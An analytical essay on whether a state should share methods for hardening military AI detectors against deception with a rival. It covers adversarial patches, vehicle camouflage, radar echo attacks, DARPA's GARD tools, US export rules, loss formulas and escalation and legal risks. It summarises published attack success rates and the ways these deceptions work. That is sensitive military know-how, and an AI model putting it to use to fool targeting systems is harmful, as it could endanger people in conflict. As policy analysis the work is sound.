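The sharer could give away one hardening method and use another on its own systems. That protects it against attacks tailored to the shared method, but it helps less against attacks built on one model and transferred to another. Fenaux and colleagues found that hardened models from many different papers were vulnerable to attacks developed on the others. Leaving its own systems unhardened would be worse, since the rival could then attack them using ordinary substitute models.

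An exchange that teaches both sides the same amount can still harm one more than the other. The side that relies more on AI to find targets has more to lose, and the side that practises deception more can make better use of what it learns. If Western forces practise deception less than China's do, as Ryan and Singer and Defense One argue, the Western side could end up worse off from such an exchange.

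### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers expect a cipher to stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. The rule goes back to an 1883 work by Auguste Kerckhoffs, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites that work when it argues that testers of AI defences should assume an attacker who adapts to the design. The only secret in a good cipher is the key, a string of digits that its owner can replace at will. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing the design gives an enemy no practical way to avoid searching through them.

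If a hardened detector met this standard, a state could publish the hardening method without helping a rival attack the detector. The weights would serve as the secret key, but they are poorly suited to that role. An attacker needs the exact key to decrypt a message, but can make a working adversarial patch using a model that only resembles the target. A compromised key is also easy to replace, while retraining a detector from a new random start probably leaves many of the old weaknesses in place.

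Most filters fail Kerckhoffs's rule, because they work only until the attacker learns what they detect. Adversarial training comes closer to meeting it. The best classifier on the public ranking that Djilani and colleagues used still classifies about 60 per cent of images correctly when the attacker has its weights, which is a harsher test than the rule requires. But 60 per cent would be poor for a cipher, and the figure applies only when no pixel changes by more than 4 on a scale of 255.

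Certified defences fit the rule best, since their guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows. DetectorGuard, described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, guarantees that no patch within the stated limits can hide an object it has certified. However, certified defences can be less accurate under attack than defences without guarantees. When Zheng and colleagues attacked one detector with a single patch per picture, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker kept average precision at 68.5 and 69.2, while the best filter, which has no guarantee, reached 87.4.

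A deceiver who knows the limits of a certificate can also go beyond them. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, points out that defences generally counter specific attacks and that an attacker needs only one route the defender has left open. A cipher has far fewer such routes than a drone because its designers control the form of every message, while a drone has to look at whatever the enemy puts on the ground.

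### When the sharer comes out ahead

A sharer should compare the hardened rival with the rival it would otherwise have faced, which might have hardened in secret. Let $h$ be the chance that the rival would have done so. Let $s_0$ be the success rate of a deception against an unhardened rival, $s_b$ the rate against one that hardened in an unknown way, and $s_k$ the rate against one that uses the shared recipe. If the rival is certain to adopt what it receives, the sharer's deception does better after sharing when

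$$s_k > (1-h)\,s_0 + h\,s_b, \quad \text{that is, when } h > \frac{s_0 - s_k}{s_0 - s_b}$$

As a rough guide, the printed suits succeeded in 96 per cent of frames against the unhardened detector. Against the hardened one, they succeeded in 5 per cent when the attacker ignored the hardening and 77 per cent when the attacker had the hardened model. If knowing the recipe were as good as having the model, sharing would help the attacker once the chance of secret hardening exceeded about 21 per cent. If it closed only a third of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent, the share that the hardened substitute closed against Swin-L, $s_k$ would be 29 per cent and the chance would have to exceed about 74 per cent. The one-third figure comes from image classifiers and the others from clothing, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the answer is to $s_k$.

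Even 74 per cent is too favourable to sharing, because a sharer that thought its rival had probably hardened its AI would compute its patterns on a public hardened model. If that also closed a third of the gap, $s_b$ would equal $s_k$, and the condition would require $h$ to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Sharing improves the sharer's deceptions only if the recipe helps it more than a good guess and a public model would.

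That could happen if the sharer has already found an attack that beats the recipe, perhaps through a re-test like Tramèr and colleagues', and the rival adopts the recipe largely unchanged without finding the same attack. It would also help if the rival had been almost certain to harden its systems soon anyway and the sharer's own forces didn't depend on the recipe. But Tramèr and colleagues needed only papers, source code and known techniques for their re-test, and Zheng and colleagues, who re-tested the patch defences, work mostly at Chinese universities. A capable rival can look for the same weakness and, if it finds it, fix it or exploit it in any of the sharer's systems that also have it.

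For a decoy gun that looks right to the rival's sensors, all three success rates are nearly the same, because adversarial training barely affects it. If the rival adopted the recipe, such decoys would work almost as well as before, and knowing the recipe would barely help the sharer improve them.

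## What a rival gains beyond what is already published

A country loses nothing by sharing a method that its rival could already download. This is often the case with general robustness methods, because the United States has published many of them.

### What DARPA gave away

In December 2021 DARPA released software, data and teaching material from Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its research programme on defending AI against deliberate attacks. DARPA (2021) announced four main items:

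- Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a programming library of attacks and defences that Armory draws on. It began outside GARD, as an open-source IBM project, and also covers data poisoning and attempts to copy a model.
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings, for testing object detectors.
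- A self-study collection from Google Research of "test dummies", defences that rest on common ideas and that the researchers know to be broken. Readers practise by finding the flaws.

Working through the test dummies teaches a rival the skill that Tramèr and colleagues used to beat thirteen published defences. The rival gets better at spotting bad defences and at attacking the sharer's.

The software is still easy to get. Two Six Technologies developed *Armory-library*, the successor to Armory, with funding from DARPA and a US Army contract. Its page gives a one-line installation command and a worked example that anyone can run free on Google's servers. The example attacks a program that sorts photographs of food, so the user still has to do all the work of adapting it to trucks and drones.

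Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, gave two reasons for openness. In DARPA's announcement, he pointed to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a design has improved the technology. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, he said he wanted to "get the knowledge out" so that developers, including commercial companies whose AI the military might buy, could build systems with defenses. He also said the tools should help make "all systems" safe.

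The re-tests support Draper's first reason, since researchers found the flaws in those thirteen defences by reading public papers and code. But a rival's engineers can read the same corrections, and "all systems" includes the rival's drones. Draper didn't discuss in these statements what a hostile army might do with the tools. His second reason becomes stronger as the armed forces buy more commercial AI, because suppliers can't use a defence that is kept secret from them.

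DARPA did not publish everything. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that the agency had passed tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could customise them for military use, while open-source versions went to everyone. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025. Turek didn't describe the customised versions. Draper had already said that a related programme would deal more specifically with the military.

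Turek's remarks came more than two years after the public release, and Bastian complained even later that the military lacked adequate tools for AI red-teaming. If the country that paid for the toolbox needed that long, downloading it won't by itself give a rival a hardened drone.

### How much China already knows

How much a handover adds depends on the rival. China, the one American policymakers discuss most, publishes more research on attacking and defending machine learning than any other country, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's count covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every country with at least one author on it.

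| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8,984 | 6,064 |
| Share of the world total | 27% | 18% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | +105% | −9% |
| Citations per article | 25.9 | 43.3 |
| Articles on a shorter list, apparently the most cited tenth | 1,084 | 854 |
| Citations per article on that list | 129.2 | 226.4 |

American papers still attract more citations each, so the United States may produce more of the ideas that others build on. But nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore. China's lead in the number of articles is fairly new. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) found that American robustness papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones up to 2020, though it grouped papers by citation links and so counted a different set.

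China is weaker in AI safety research generally than in adversarial robustness. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found American authors on 58 per cent of the most-cited articles and Chinese authors on 20 per cent. General instruction in robustness would therefore teach China relatively little compared with other safety topics the two governments might discuss.

Paper counts measure research effort but not whether an army can use the results. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2023) found that Australia, Britain and the United States together led in highly cited papers on adversarial AI from 2018 to 2022. From 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies the institute tracks, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist. That article gives no separate figure for adversarial AI, and the institute treats its counts more as a guide to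 future technology than to present capability.

### Work from China's military institutions

Some of the Chinese research comes from the armed forces' own institutions. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng et al., 2022) came mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. The paper describes an attack on software that recognises vehicles in radar images. The attack adds bright echoes, like those from a small metal structure, and computes where to put them. One added echo fooled eight different networks 53.7 per cent of the time on average. Two raised that to 77.1 per cent and three to 87.2. In one example, a network identified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97 per cent confidence.

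The Chinese team worked out for itself which changes a radar opponent could physically make, then retrained one network on images altered in those ways. This raised the network's accuracy under the attack by more than 40 per cent on average. Retraining on standard pixel-by-pixel perturbations gave almost no protection, so a general recipe for adversarial training copied from work on photographs would have failed here.

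Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues simulated much the same attack for RAND in the same year, using corner reflectors, and also found that retraining largely undid it. Researchers working for opposing defence establishments thus published the same attack and remedy at about the same time, apparently without help from each other. The Chinese team used MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from a US military research programme in the 1990s. Both studies added the echoes by computer, so neither shows how well retraining works against real reflectors on a real vehicle.

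Three months before the GARD release, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) described a way to compute camouflage for a whole vehicle. Most of the team belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. They computed the pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on four other detectors. In simulated street scenes, these detectors correctly found 82 to 92 per cent of ordinary cars but only 29 to 34 per cent of camouflaged cars.

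Defenders can use such attacks too. *RAUCA* (2024), a later paper on vehicle camouflage by researchers with Chinese state funding, recommends retraining detectors on its patterns and using the attack for testing before release. A state that tells China about a basic method for resisting camouflage patterns is therefore sharing something Chinese researchers already recommend to others.

Americans contributed openly to some of the published research. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, September 2021) is a robustness benchmark led from Beihang University, which has long worked for China's defence industry. Its co-authors came from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, the University of California, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins University and Oxford. They compared 49 standard network designs, over 1,200 computer-generated ones and more than ten training techniques, and released their tools, data and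 over 100 trained models. They found that neither a bigger model nor more data improved the robustness of some lightweight networks, which matters for drones because they carry small computers.

Such collaboration may become rarer. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which draws on more than 7 million papers, describes the two countries' research drifting apart. A break in collaboration would slow the exchange of unpublished know-how between colleagues, but each side could still read what the other published.

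### From general principles to results in the field

Robustness knowledge ranges from general principles to facts about one drone in service. The more specific it is to a particular sensor, target and place, the less of it anyone publishes and the more a rival gains from being given it. The times below are rough judgements for a rival with China's research base, because nobody has measured them.

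| Kind of knowledge | Example | Public? | Time for the rival to get it alone | What the rival still needs in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Train on the most harmful permitted change; test with adaptive attacks | Yes | None | A method, data and everything below |
| Published algorithms | The attacks and defences in ART | Yes | Days or weeks to learn to use them | Labelled pictures, computing power, engineers |
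| Tuned recipes | ARMOR; settings that suit one drone's camera | Some | Weeks to months | Local pictures, retraining, checks on clean performance |
| Field data and known deceptions | Pictures of the nets, paint and decoys that the sharer uses | Little | Days in a war, perhaps years in peacetime | Sensors that can register a difference, fast updates |
| Results on fielded systems | Patterns that still fool a drone in service | No | No fixed time, since it takes capture or spying | Almost nothing, if the aim is to attack that drone |

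An exchange limited to public information can still give a rival something valuable, because the sharer can point out which published methods work. A government that had secretly tested fifty published defences, for example, could save a rival months of work by naming the two that withstood attack.

Tuned recipes are the hardest methods to classify as already public or new to a rival. ARMOR is public and used only 780 training images, but Wang and colleagues' detector had already learned from COWC, a public collection of cars photographed from above. An army that wanted to find rocket launchers would first need a similar collection of rocket launcher images. The 63 test images also came from the end of the same video feed as the training images, so the results show little about how well the recipe would work over a different street. A sharer that had repeated the work over many landscapes,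 with real military vehicles, could give a rival something that the published recipe doesn't contain.

Some public advice at this level is specific enough to act on. Woo and Lee recommend training on patches placed where an opponent would put them, searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns, and checking whether detections stay consistent between video frames, which would catch a truck that the detector finds in some frames and misses in others. They derived this advice from attacks on a single detector, so a rival would have to test whether it holds for others.

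The harm from sharing field data depends on whose deceptions the data show. Pictures of striped Russian trucks help the rival against the sharer only if the sharer also paints stripes on its trucks. Pictures of the sharer's own decoys would harm it directly, because the rival can't learn from published research what a particular army keeps in its depots. The rival has to photograph the decoys, and in peacetime the sharer can keep them under cover.

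Wartime removes much of that protection, because each use of a deception exposes it to the rival's cameras. To adapt, the rival must then label the pictures, retrain its model, test it and install it on every drone. A shared algorithm speeds up only the retraining. Training a day faster makes little difference to an army that takes three months to update its drones, but one that updates every week could use a better algorithm almost at once.

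### What US export rules allow

Two sets of American rules govern what companies and universities may share with foreigners. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods and know-how with both civil and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover whatever is on the US Munitions List.

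As of August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, excludes unclassified technology and software from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once the public can get them without limits on passing them on. The exceptions are certain encryption software and files for making firearms. A companion rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The exemption ends if they decide to keep the results confidential.

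ART and the ARMOR paper can therefore go to anyone, including SenseTime. The Commerce Department put SenseTime on its trade blacklist in 2019, but the blacklist restricts only items that the EAR cover.

ITAR has a similar exemption for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. University research loses the exemption if the university accepts limits on publication, or if the government pays for the research and controls who may see the results. GARD's public tools qualify for the exemption, but SABER's restricted exercises don't.

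The U.S. Munitions List has long covered electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM), techniques similar to AI robustness that keep a radar or radio working while an opponent jams or deceives it. In the eCFR's text of July 2026, Category XI, on military electronics, includes radar with ECCM but exempts five basic techniques, such as automatic gain control, which turns the receiver down when signals get too strong. The category also includes radios that use ECCM against disruption, and radar that can tell a ballistic missile's warhead from debris or countermeasures. U.S. law therefore already controls some equipment because it resists deception.

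Like the table above, the exemptions go from the general to the specific. The list exempts basic techniques that any radar engineer knows, but controls the more advanced ones. Its item on electronic warfare equipment also exempts systems that protect satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing, probably because airlines and shipping need them too.

Category XI doesn't name machine learning, adversarial examples or robustness training. A training method isn't a radar, so the ECCM item doesn't reach it directly. It could still come under control through the equipment that it protects:

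- The list includes radar that recognises targets automatically, with "tank versus car" as its example, if the radar resolves details smaller than 0.3 metres. Unpublished technical data directly related to such a radar are controlled too, and instructions for hardening its recognition software would probably count.
- It includes test sets specially designed for listed radar and electronic warfare equipment. A general test library like Armory doesn't fit that description, but a kit built to attack one military radar might.
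- It includes electronic systems in development with Pentagon money, unless the contract identifies them as meant for both civil and military use.

Optical sights, cameras and fire-control equipment come under a separate category, XII, so a lawyer advising on a camera drone would have to check that too. The rules on hiding people also predate printed patterns. Category X covers clothing and face paint that reduce detection by radar or infrared sensors at wavelengths above 900 nanometres. A shirt printed to fool an ordinary camera works in visible light, so it falls outside that item.

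AI robustness as such is not on the part of the list that controls ECCM. Published methods can be shared abroad freely, but an unpublished method tuned to a listed weapon or radar probably needs a State Department licence. An unpublished method for an ordinary commercial camera falls under the EAR, and whether it needs a licence depends on who receives it and for what use.

Publishing a method is also different from helping someone use it. ITAR controls "defence services", which include helping foreigners design or build listed equipment, and the United States generally refuses licences for China. An American engineer who helped harden a Chinese military radar would probably break the rules even if every technique came from a public paper. These rules restrict private parties far more than the government. Washington could authorise an exchange of robustness methods, so the law doesn't settle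 whether it should.

### Whether a lead of months matters

In response to the point that China would find most techniques by itself, RAND argued that even a few months' lead could matter. Sharing principles and published algorithms gives up no lead. Sharing tuned recipes might, and the value of that lead depends on when the rival would have to fight.

Suppose sharing a recipe lets a rival harden its drones six months earlier than it otherwise would, and the chance of war in any year is 3 per cent. The chance that a war starts within those six months is about 1.5 per cent. If one did, withholding the recipe would have kept the sharer's patches working for only the first three months of the war on average, because the rival would have hardened its drones by then anyway. The six-month and 3 per cent figures are invented, but even tripling the annual chance of war would leave the chance of one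 starting within the six months below 5 per cent.

The same six months would matter far more to two countries already at war. Each new deception works until the other side has seen it often enough to retrain, so a recipe that speeds up retraining makes every later deception stop working sooner. Countries at war rarely hold scientific exchanges, but a state might share methods with a friendly government that passes them on to one of the combatants.

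RAND's claim is stronger for AI techniques that speed up further research, because an early lead in those can grow. A hardened truck detector, by contrast, does little to help its owner build the next model. And if AI research speeds up, as RAND feared, a rival would rediscover an unpublished method sooner, so keeping it secret would preserve a shorter lead.

The case for secrecy is stronger for anything that shortens the time needed to field a system, such as a tested recipe for a particular drone or the toolkit that SABER is meant to produce. These would save the most time for a country with drones but few machine-learning researchers. Such a country can download ART as easily as China can, but it has fewer people who can use it to build a detector that works over its own roads.

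## What the lost options are worth

Hardening a rival's detector costs a state nothing if the state would never have tried to fool that detector. It costs a great deal if the state would have fooled it every day of a war. A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = n \cdot v \cdot a \cdot t \cdot (s_0 - s_1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times a month the sharer uses the deception, and $v$ is the value of one success. $a$ is the chance that the rival fields the shared method, and $t$ is how many months sooner the rival hardens its system because of the sharing. The deception's success rate is $s_0$ before the hardening and $s_1$ afterwards.

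Suppose an army sends trucks with patterned roofs past enemy drones 100 times a month, and each truck that gets past is worth 1 ($v = 1$). The rival has an even chance of fielding the shared method and would otherwise have hardened its drones six months later. Hardening cuts the trucks' success rate from 0.6 to 0.2. These numbers are invented. The table shows the result and how it changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

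| Case | Calculation | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 × 0.5 × 6 × (0.6 − 0.2) | 120 |
| The sharer adapts its patterns, so $s_1$ is 0.4 | 100 × 0.5 × 6 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 60 |
| The sharer switches to a deception that works half the time against any detector | 100 × 0.5 × 6 × (0.6 − 0.5) | 30 |
| The method is already public, so $t$ is 1 | 100 × 0.5 × 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) | 20 |
| The deception is a good decoy, which hardening barely affects | 100 × 0.5 × 6 × (0.6 − 0.6) | 0 |

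Because the formula multiplies its terms, the loss is small if any one of them is near zero. For example, a government that knows its method is already in standard textbooks doesn't need to estimate the other terms.

The figure of 100 uses a month assumes a war. The chance used earlier that a war starts within the six months is 1.5 per cent, and on average three of those months would be left when it did. The expected loss is therefore 120 × 0.5 × 0.015, or about 0.9 of a truck. For two countries already at war, the expected loss is the full 120 trucks.

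### The inputs nobody can measure well

The success rates are the easiest to test, though researchers have mostly measured them on civilian cars and printed clothing. An army can try its patterns on its own detectors, but seldom on the rival's. Estimating the lead time $t$ requires guessing how fast the rival's engineers work.

The rival will keep $a$ secret. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) expects limits on cost, weight and endurance to make new protection hard to add as weapons get cheaper. Those limits apply much more to an extra radar on a small drone than to retrained software, which adds no weight.

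The value of one success, $v$, is the hardest to estimate, because a truck that gets past a drone may be carrying bread or the only bridging equipment in the sector. A monthly count of successes also misses the value of a single deception with a very large effect. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for example, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that the main attack would come near Calais.

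The uncertainties multiply as well. If $n$ stays at 100 and $v$ at 1, while $a$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, $t$ from 1 to 12 months, and the drop in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss ranges from 1 to 540 trucks. The formula is still useful for comparing methods, since many of the same unknowns apply to each.

### When a success harms the deceiver

So far $v$ has been positive. But a deception can succeed and leave the deceiver worse off, for example if the rival reacts to a false target by starting a larger war. Let $b$ be the military benefit of a success, $p$ the chance that the success sets off some serious harm to the deceiver, and $h$ the size of that harm:

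$$v = b - p \cdot h$$

The value $v$ is negative whenever $p$ is greater than $b/h$. If the benefit is one truck and the harm is as bad as losing 10,000 trucks, $v$ is negative at any chance above 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, $v$ is 1 − 10, or −9. With two uses a month and the other numbers as before, hardening prevents 2.4 successes, so the loss is −21.6, which means the sharer gains by giving the method away.

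Nuclear early warning is the clearest case. The nuclear powers watch for missile launches with satellites and radars, and Kunertova expects software that sorts sensor data into categories to become important there. If a spoofed signal made the software report an attack, the deceiver could face a real nuclear strike in return. False data has reached warning systems before. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for training appeared on the live screens of the US warning centres, and fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

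Hiding a real launch from the rival has some military use, mainly to a state that wants to strike first. A rival that fears a hidden launch may decide to launch earlier, on weaker evidence.

False drones could be dangerous too. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks", including drone attacks, as a condition for using nuclear weapons. The text refers to reliable data about a massive launch that crosses Russia's border. An opponent that filled Russian radar screens with a false swarm to protect a small real one would imitate that condition.

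The formula understates the harm of deceiving early-warning systems, because it counts only successful deceptions. A rival that catches somebody feeding false data into its warning system may take this for the start of an attack. Hardening the system makes detection more likely, so sharing robustness methods for early warning would work best alongside a promise not to interfere. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, proposes such a promise in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese scholars. The United States and China would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. His wording wouldn't cover a spoof made without AI.

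Deceptions can also move fire onto civilians. In 1944, British intelligence used double agents to tell Germany that its V-1 flying bombs were landing too far to the north-west, so that German crews would shorten the range. More bombs would then fall on the south-eastern suburbs and fewer on the crowded centre of London. The Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, objected to deciding which Londoners the bombs would hit. The planners expected fewer deaths overall, so $v$ may well have been positive even after subtracting the people killed in the suburbs.

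An army defending its own country faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it sets up decoy guns. A successful decoy draws shells, and if it stands beside a village, some of them will hit the army's own citizens. A pattern that made the rival's software mistake buses for troop carriers would be far worse, and its only military benefit would be the ammunition the rival wasted.

### Which deceptions widen a war

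Planners would argue about the cases that fall between a hidden truck and a false nuclear alarm. For her study, done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington. The participants imagined a fast attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones and ranked seven responses by how far each might escalate the conflict.

The participants considered diplomacy and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, the most acceptable responses, often in combination. Missiles and guns, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves came next. The participants considered a nuclear explosion set off for its electromagnetic pulse the most escalatory response and unacceptable over NATO territory. They treated economic sanctions as a slower tool.

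The participants thought that whether a conflict escalates depends on which target is hit, what damage it suffers and whether people die, and that using AI doesn't escalate it by itself. On that view, making a drone miss a truck carries little risk of widening a war, and $v$ stays positive for most battlefield deception.

But they also thought that speed and opacity make accidental escalation more likely. Officers may not be able to tell interference from a fault in a complex system. Under time pressure, they may rely on output that somebody has corrupted. A spoofed target near a border could lead an air-defence crew to shoot down a neutral aircraft, and the rival might then blame the deceiver, its own software or the neutral country.

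The ranking is the opinion of one group of mostly Western experts about one scenario, in which NATO was defending itself. Russian or Chinese officers might order the list differently, and their judgement is what matters when the deceived system belongs to them.

Sisson, a Brookings scholar, gives a wider list of what could start a military crisis involving AI. It includes technical faults and the deliberate or accidental corruption, distortion and flooding of an AI system, the last three of which cover most of counter-AI. She adds that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any such crisis. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors, agrees, because there are too few data on real failures of military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could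 start or prolong a war are still lacking.

So nobody can give $p$ a value. This matters little in extreme cases. No plausible benefit from a false nuclear alarm could outweigh the harm, and hiding a truck from a drone over an existing front line is very unlikely to start a new war. In cases between these, such as false targets near a neutral border, two careful analysts could disagree about whether $v$ is even positive.

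A negative $v$ also produces a gain only if the shared method changes the success rate. Adversarial training barely affects a good decoy, so sharing it would do little for the village next to the decoy guns. For early warning, the useful methods are checking one kind of sensor against another and setting rules for when software should abstain. The United States and Russia have had decades to develop such checks, so $t$ is small for them. China's warning system is newer, so China may have more to learn.

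### Ruses, perfidy and software

Some deceptions are illegal, and a state shouldn't count losing them as a disadvantage. The main rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States isn't, but it accepts an older rule against killing or wounding an enemy treacherously.

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it leads the adversary to believe that the law of war protects him or someone else, and the deceiver intends to betray that belief. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then shooting, and another is pretending to be a civilian in order to attack. The article expressly allows ruses, which mislead the adversary about something other than legal protection, and gives "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and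 misinformation" as examples.

Most counter-AI is therefore lawful, because nets, inflatable guns and false radar echoes do not indicate legal protection. The difficult cases arise when the software's categories include protected objects.

| Deception | What the rival's software reports | How the law treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that hides a truck | Nothing | Ruse |
| Inflatable missile launcher in an empty field | A launcher | Ruse |
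| Missile carrier whose pattern reads as "ambulance", and which then fires on troops | An ambulance | Perfidy, if the rule covers beliefs held only by software |
| The same carrier, which only drives past unharmed | An ambulance | Article 37 doesn't apply, because nobody is killed, injured or captured |
| Missile carrier with a painted red cross | An ambulance | Article 38 forbids misuse of the emblem, whether or not anyone is hurt |
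| Pattern that makes a civilian bus read as a troop carrier | A troop carrier | Not perfidy, but it breaks duties to spare civilians |

Lawyers disagree about the third row. A person would see a missile carrier with an odd pattern on it, and only the software would classify it as an ambulance. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations that experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, discusses a similar case. An attacker kills a commander by sending the commander's pacemaker a false signal that appears to come from a legitimate medical source. Most of the experts thought that betraying the device's confidence broke the rule. The others held that there is no confidence to betray unless the attacker affects a human being's perception.

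The wording of Article 37 supports the minority view, because it refers to leading an adversary to believe something, but the article's purpose supports the majority view. Armies spare ambulances because they trust that a vehicle that looks like an ambulance is one, and an engineer who programs a drone to spare them has acted on that trust in advance. If missile carriers keep passing as ambulances, the engineer will sooner or later remove the instruction, and drones will attack real ambulances.

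That gives a sharer a reason to help the rival resist this particular deception. If the rival's detector can't be made to classify a missile carrier as an ambulance, the rival can keep its rule against attacking ambulances, including the sharer's.

The last row falls under other articles. Article 57 requires an army to take constant care to spare civilians in all its operations, and Article 58 requires it to keep military objectives away from populated areas as far as feasible. Lawyers can argue about whether a decoy gun is a military objective, since its only military use is to be shot at, but the duty of constant care applies either way. The rival must also do everything feasible to check that its target is military, and being fooled doesn't excuse careless checking.

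### The case against hardening a rival

A critic of sharing can accept all of this and still object that the formula counts only the deceptions that fail. It leaves out that hardening also improves the rival's weapons and gives the rival a reason to field more of them.

A commander who has watched drones attack scarecrows will keep them away from important missions. If the drones stop making such mistakes, he will send them out more often, and against targets the sharer never meant to hide. To include this, add a second loss:

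$$\text{extra loss} = a \cdot t \cdot m \cdot d$$

Here $m$ is the number of additional missions the rival flies each month because it trusts the drones more, and $d$ is the average number of vehicles the sharer loses per mission. With invented values of $m = 50$ and $d = 0.2$, and $a$ and $t$ as in the first example, this comes to 30 vehicles on top of the 120. RAND made the general point in its commentary on cooperation with China, using seatbelts and Pakistan's nuclear weapons as comparisons.

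Hardening might not reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a detector picks the wrong target in 4 per cent of missions, and the rival flies 100 missions. If hardening cuts the rate to 1 per cent but the rival then flies 1,000 missions, wrong strikes rise from 4 to 10. Officers who trust the software more may also check it less.

The critic can add that deception is one of the milder things an army can do. Participants in Kunertova's workshop preferred electronic warfare to missiles. If the rival's drones no longer respond to spoofing, the defender has to shoot them down or attack their crews, and attacks that kill people are the most likely to widen a war. Her study cites research in which attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

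The critic can also answer that a state doesn't have to use the dangerous deceptions. If it considers spoofing a nuclear warning system reckless, it can forbid its forces to do so without improving the rival's system.

That last point is good but incomplete. A government controls only its own forces, and those imperfectly during a war. A third country or an armed group could spoof the same system and leave the rival to blame the wrong state. The rival also can't see a decision not to spoof, so it will go on fearing the attack, while a better warning system protects it against spoofing by anyone. But a state doesn't need to harden a rival's truck detector just to restrain itself.

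The rest of the argument holds only to the extent that fear of deception keeps the rival from fielding its AI weapons, and there is little evidence that it does. Kunertova writes that AI already suggests targets in Ukraine, and cites reports that Israel used machine learning to support targeting in Gaza. Armies that field AI despite its errors gain accuracy from hardening it, but few additional missions.

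The objection is strongest for strike drones, where better target recognition directly increases the sharer's losses. It is much weaker for missile-warning systems, which destroy nothing by themselves. But a government that trusted its warnings completely might shorten the time its leaders take to decide.

### The comparison with software vulnerabilities

The United States already has a procedure for a similar choice. When a government agency finds an unknown flaw in commercial software, it can tell the company, which then repairs the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an opponent's computers.

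The US government weighs the two interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a software flaw submits it, and a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce and State decides whether to disclose it. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence or military operations. According to the charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

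Keeping attack tools secret has gone badly wrong before. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, using a tool that Microsoft said was stolen from the US National Security Agency.

The main reason for disclosing software flaws applies poorly to sharing robustness methods. American hospitals and banks run the same software as everyone else, so fixing a flaw protects them too. If the United States privately hardens a Chinese drone, no American system becomes safer. Publishing the method would restore the benefit, because American forces and suppliers could then use it, and the benefit would be greater still if both countries built on the same public detectors.

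Software flaws also seem to stay secret longer than robustness methods. In a 2017 RAND study of about 200 exploits, which are programs that use such flaws, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile within a year. Nobody has a comparable figure for robustness methods, but American and Chinese defence researchers published the same radar attack and the same remedy in the same year. A state that withholds a robustness method therefore probably preserves a shorter lead, the $t$ in the formula, than one that withholds a software flaw.

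A repair normally closes a flaw completely, while hardening only lowers the success rate of a class of deceptions. An agency that discloses one flaw therefore loses one tool. Sharing one training method could make every printed pattern an army owns less effective, though each would still work some of the time.

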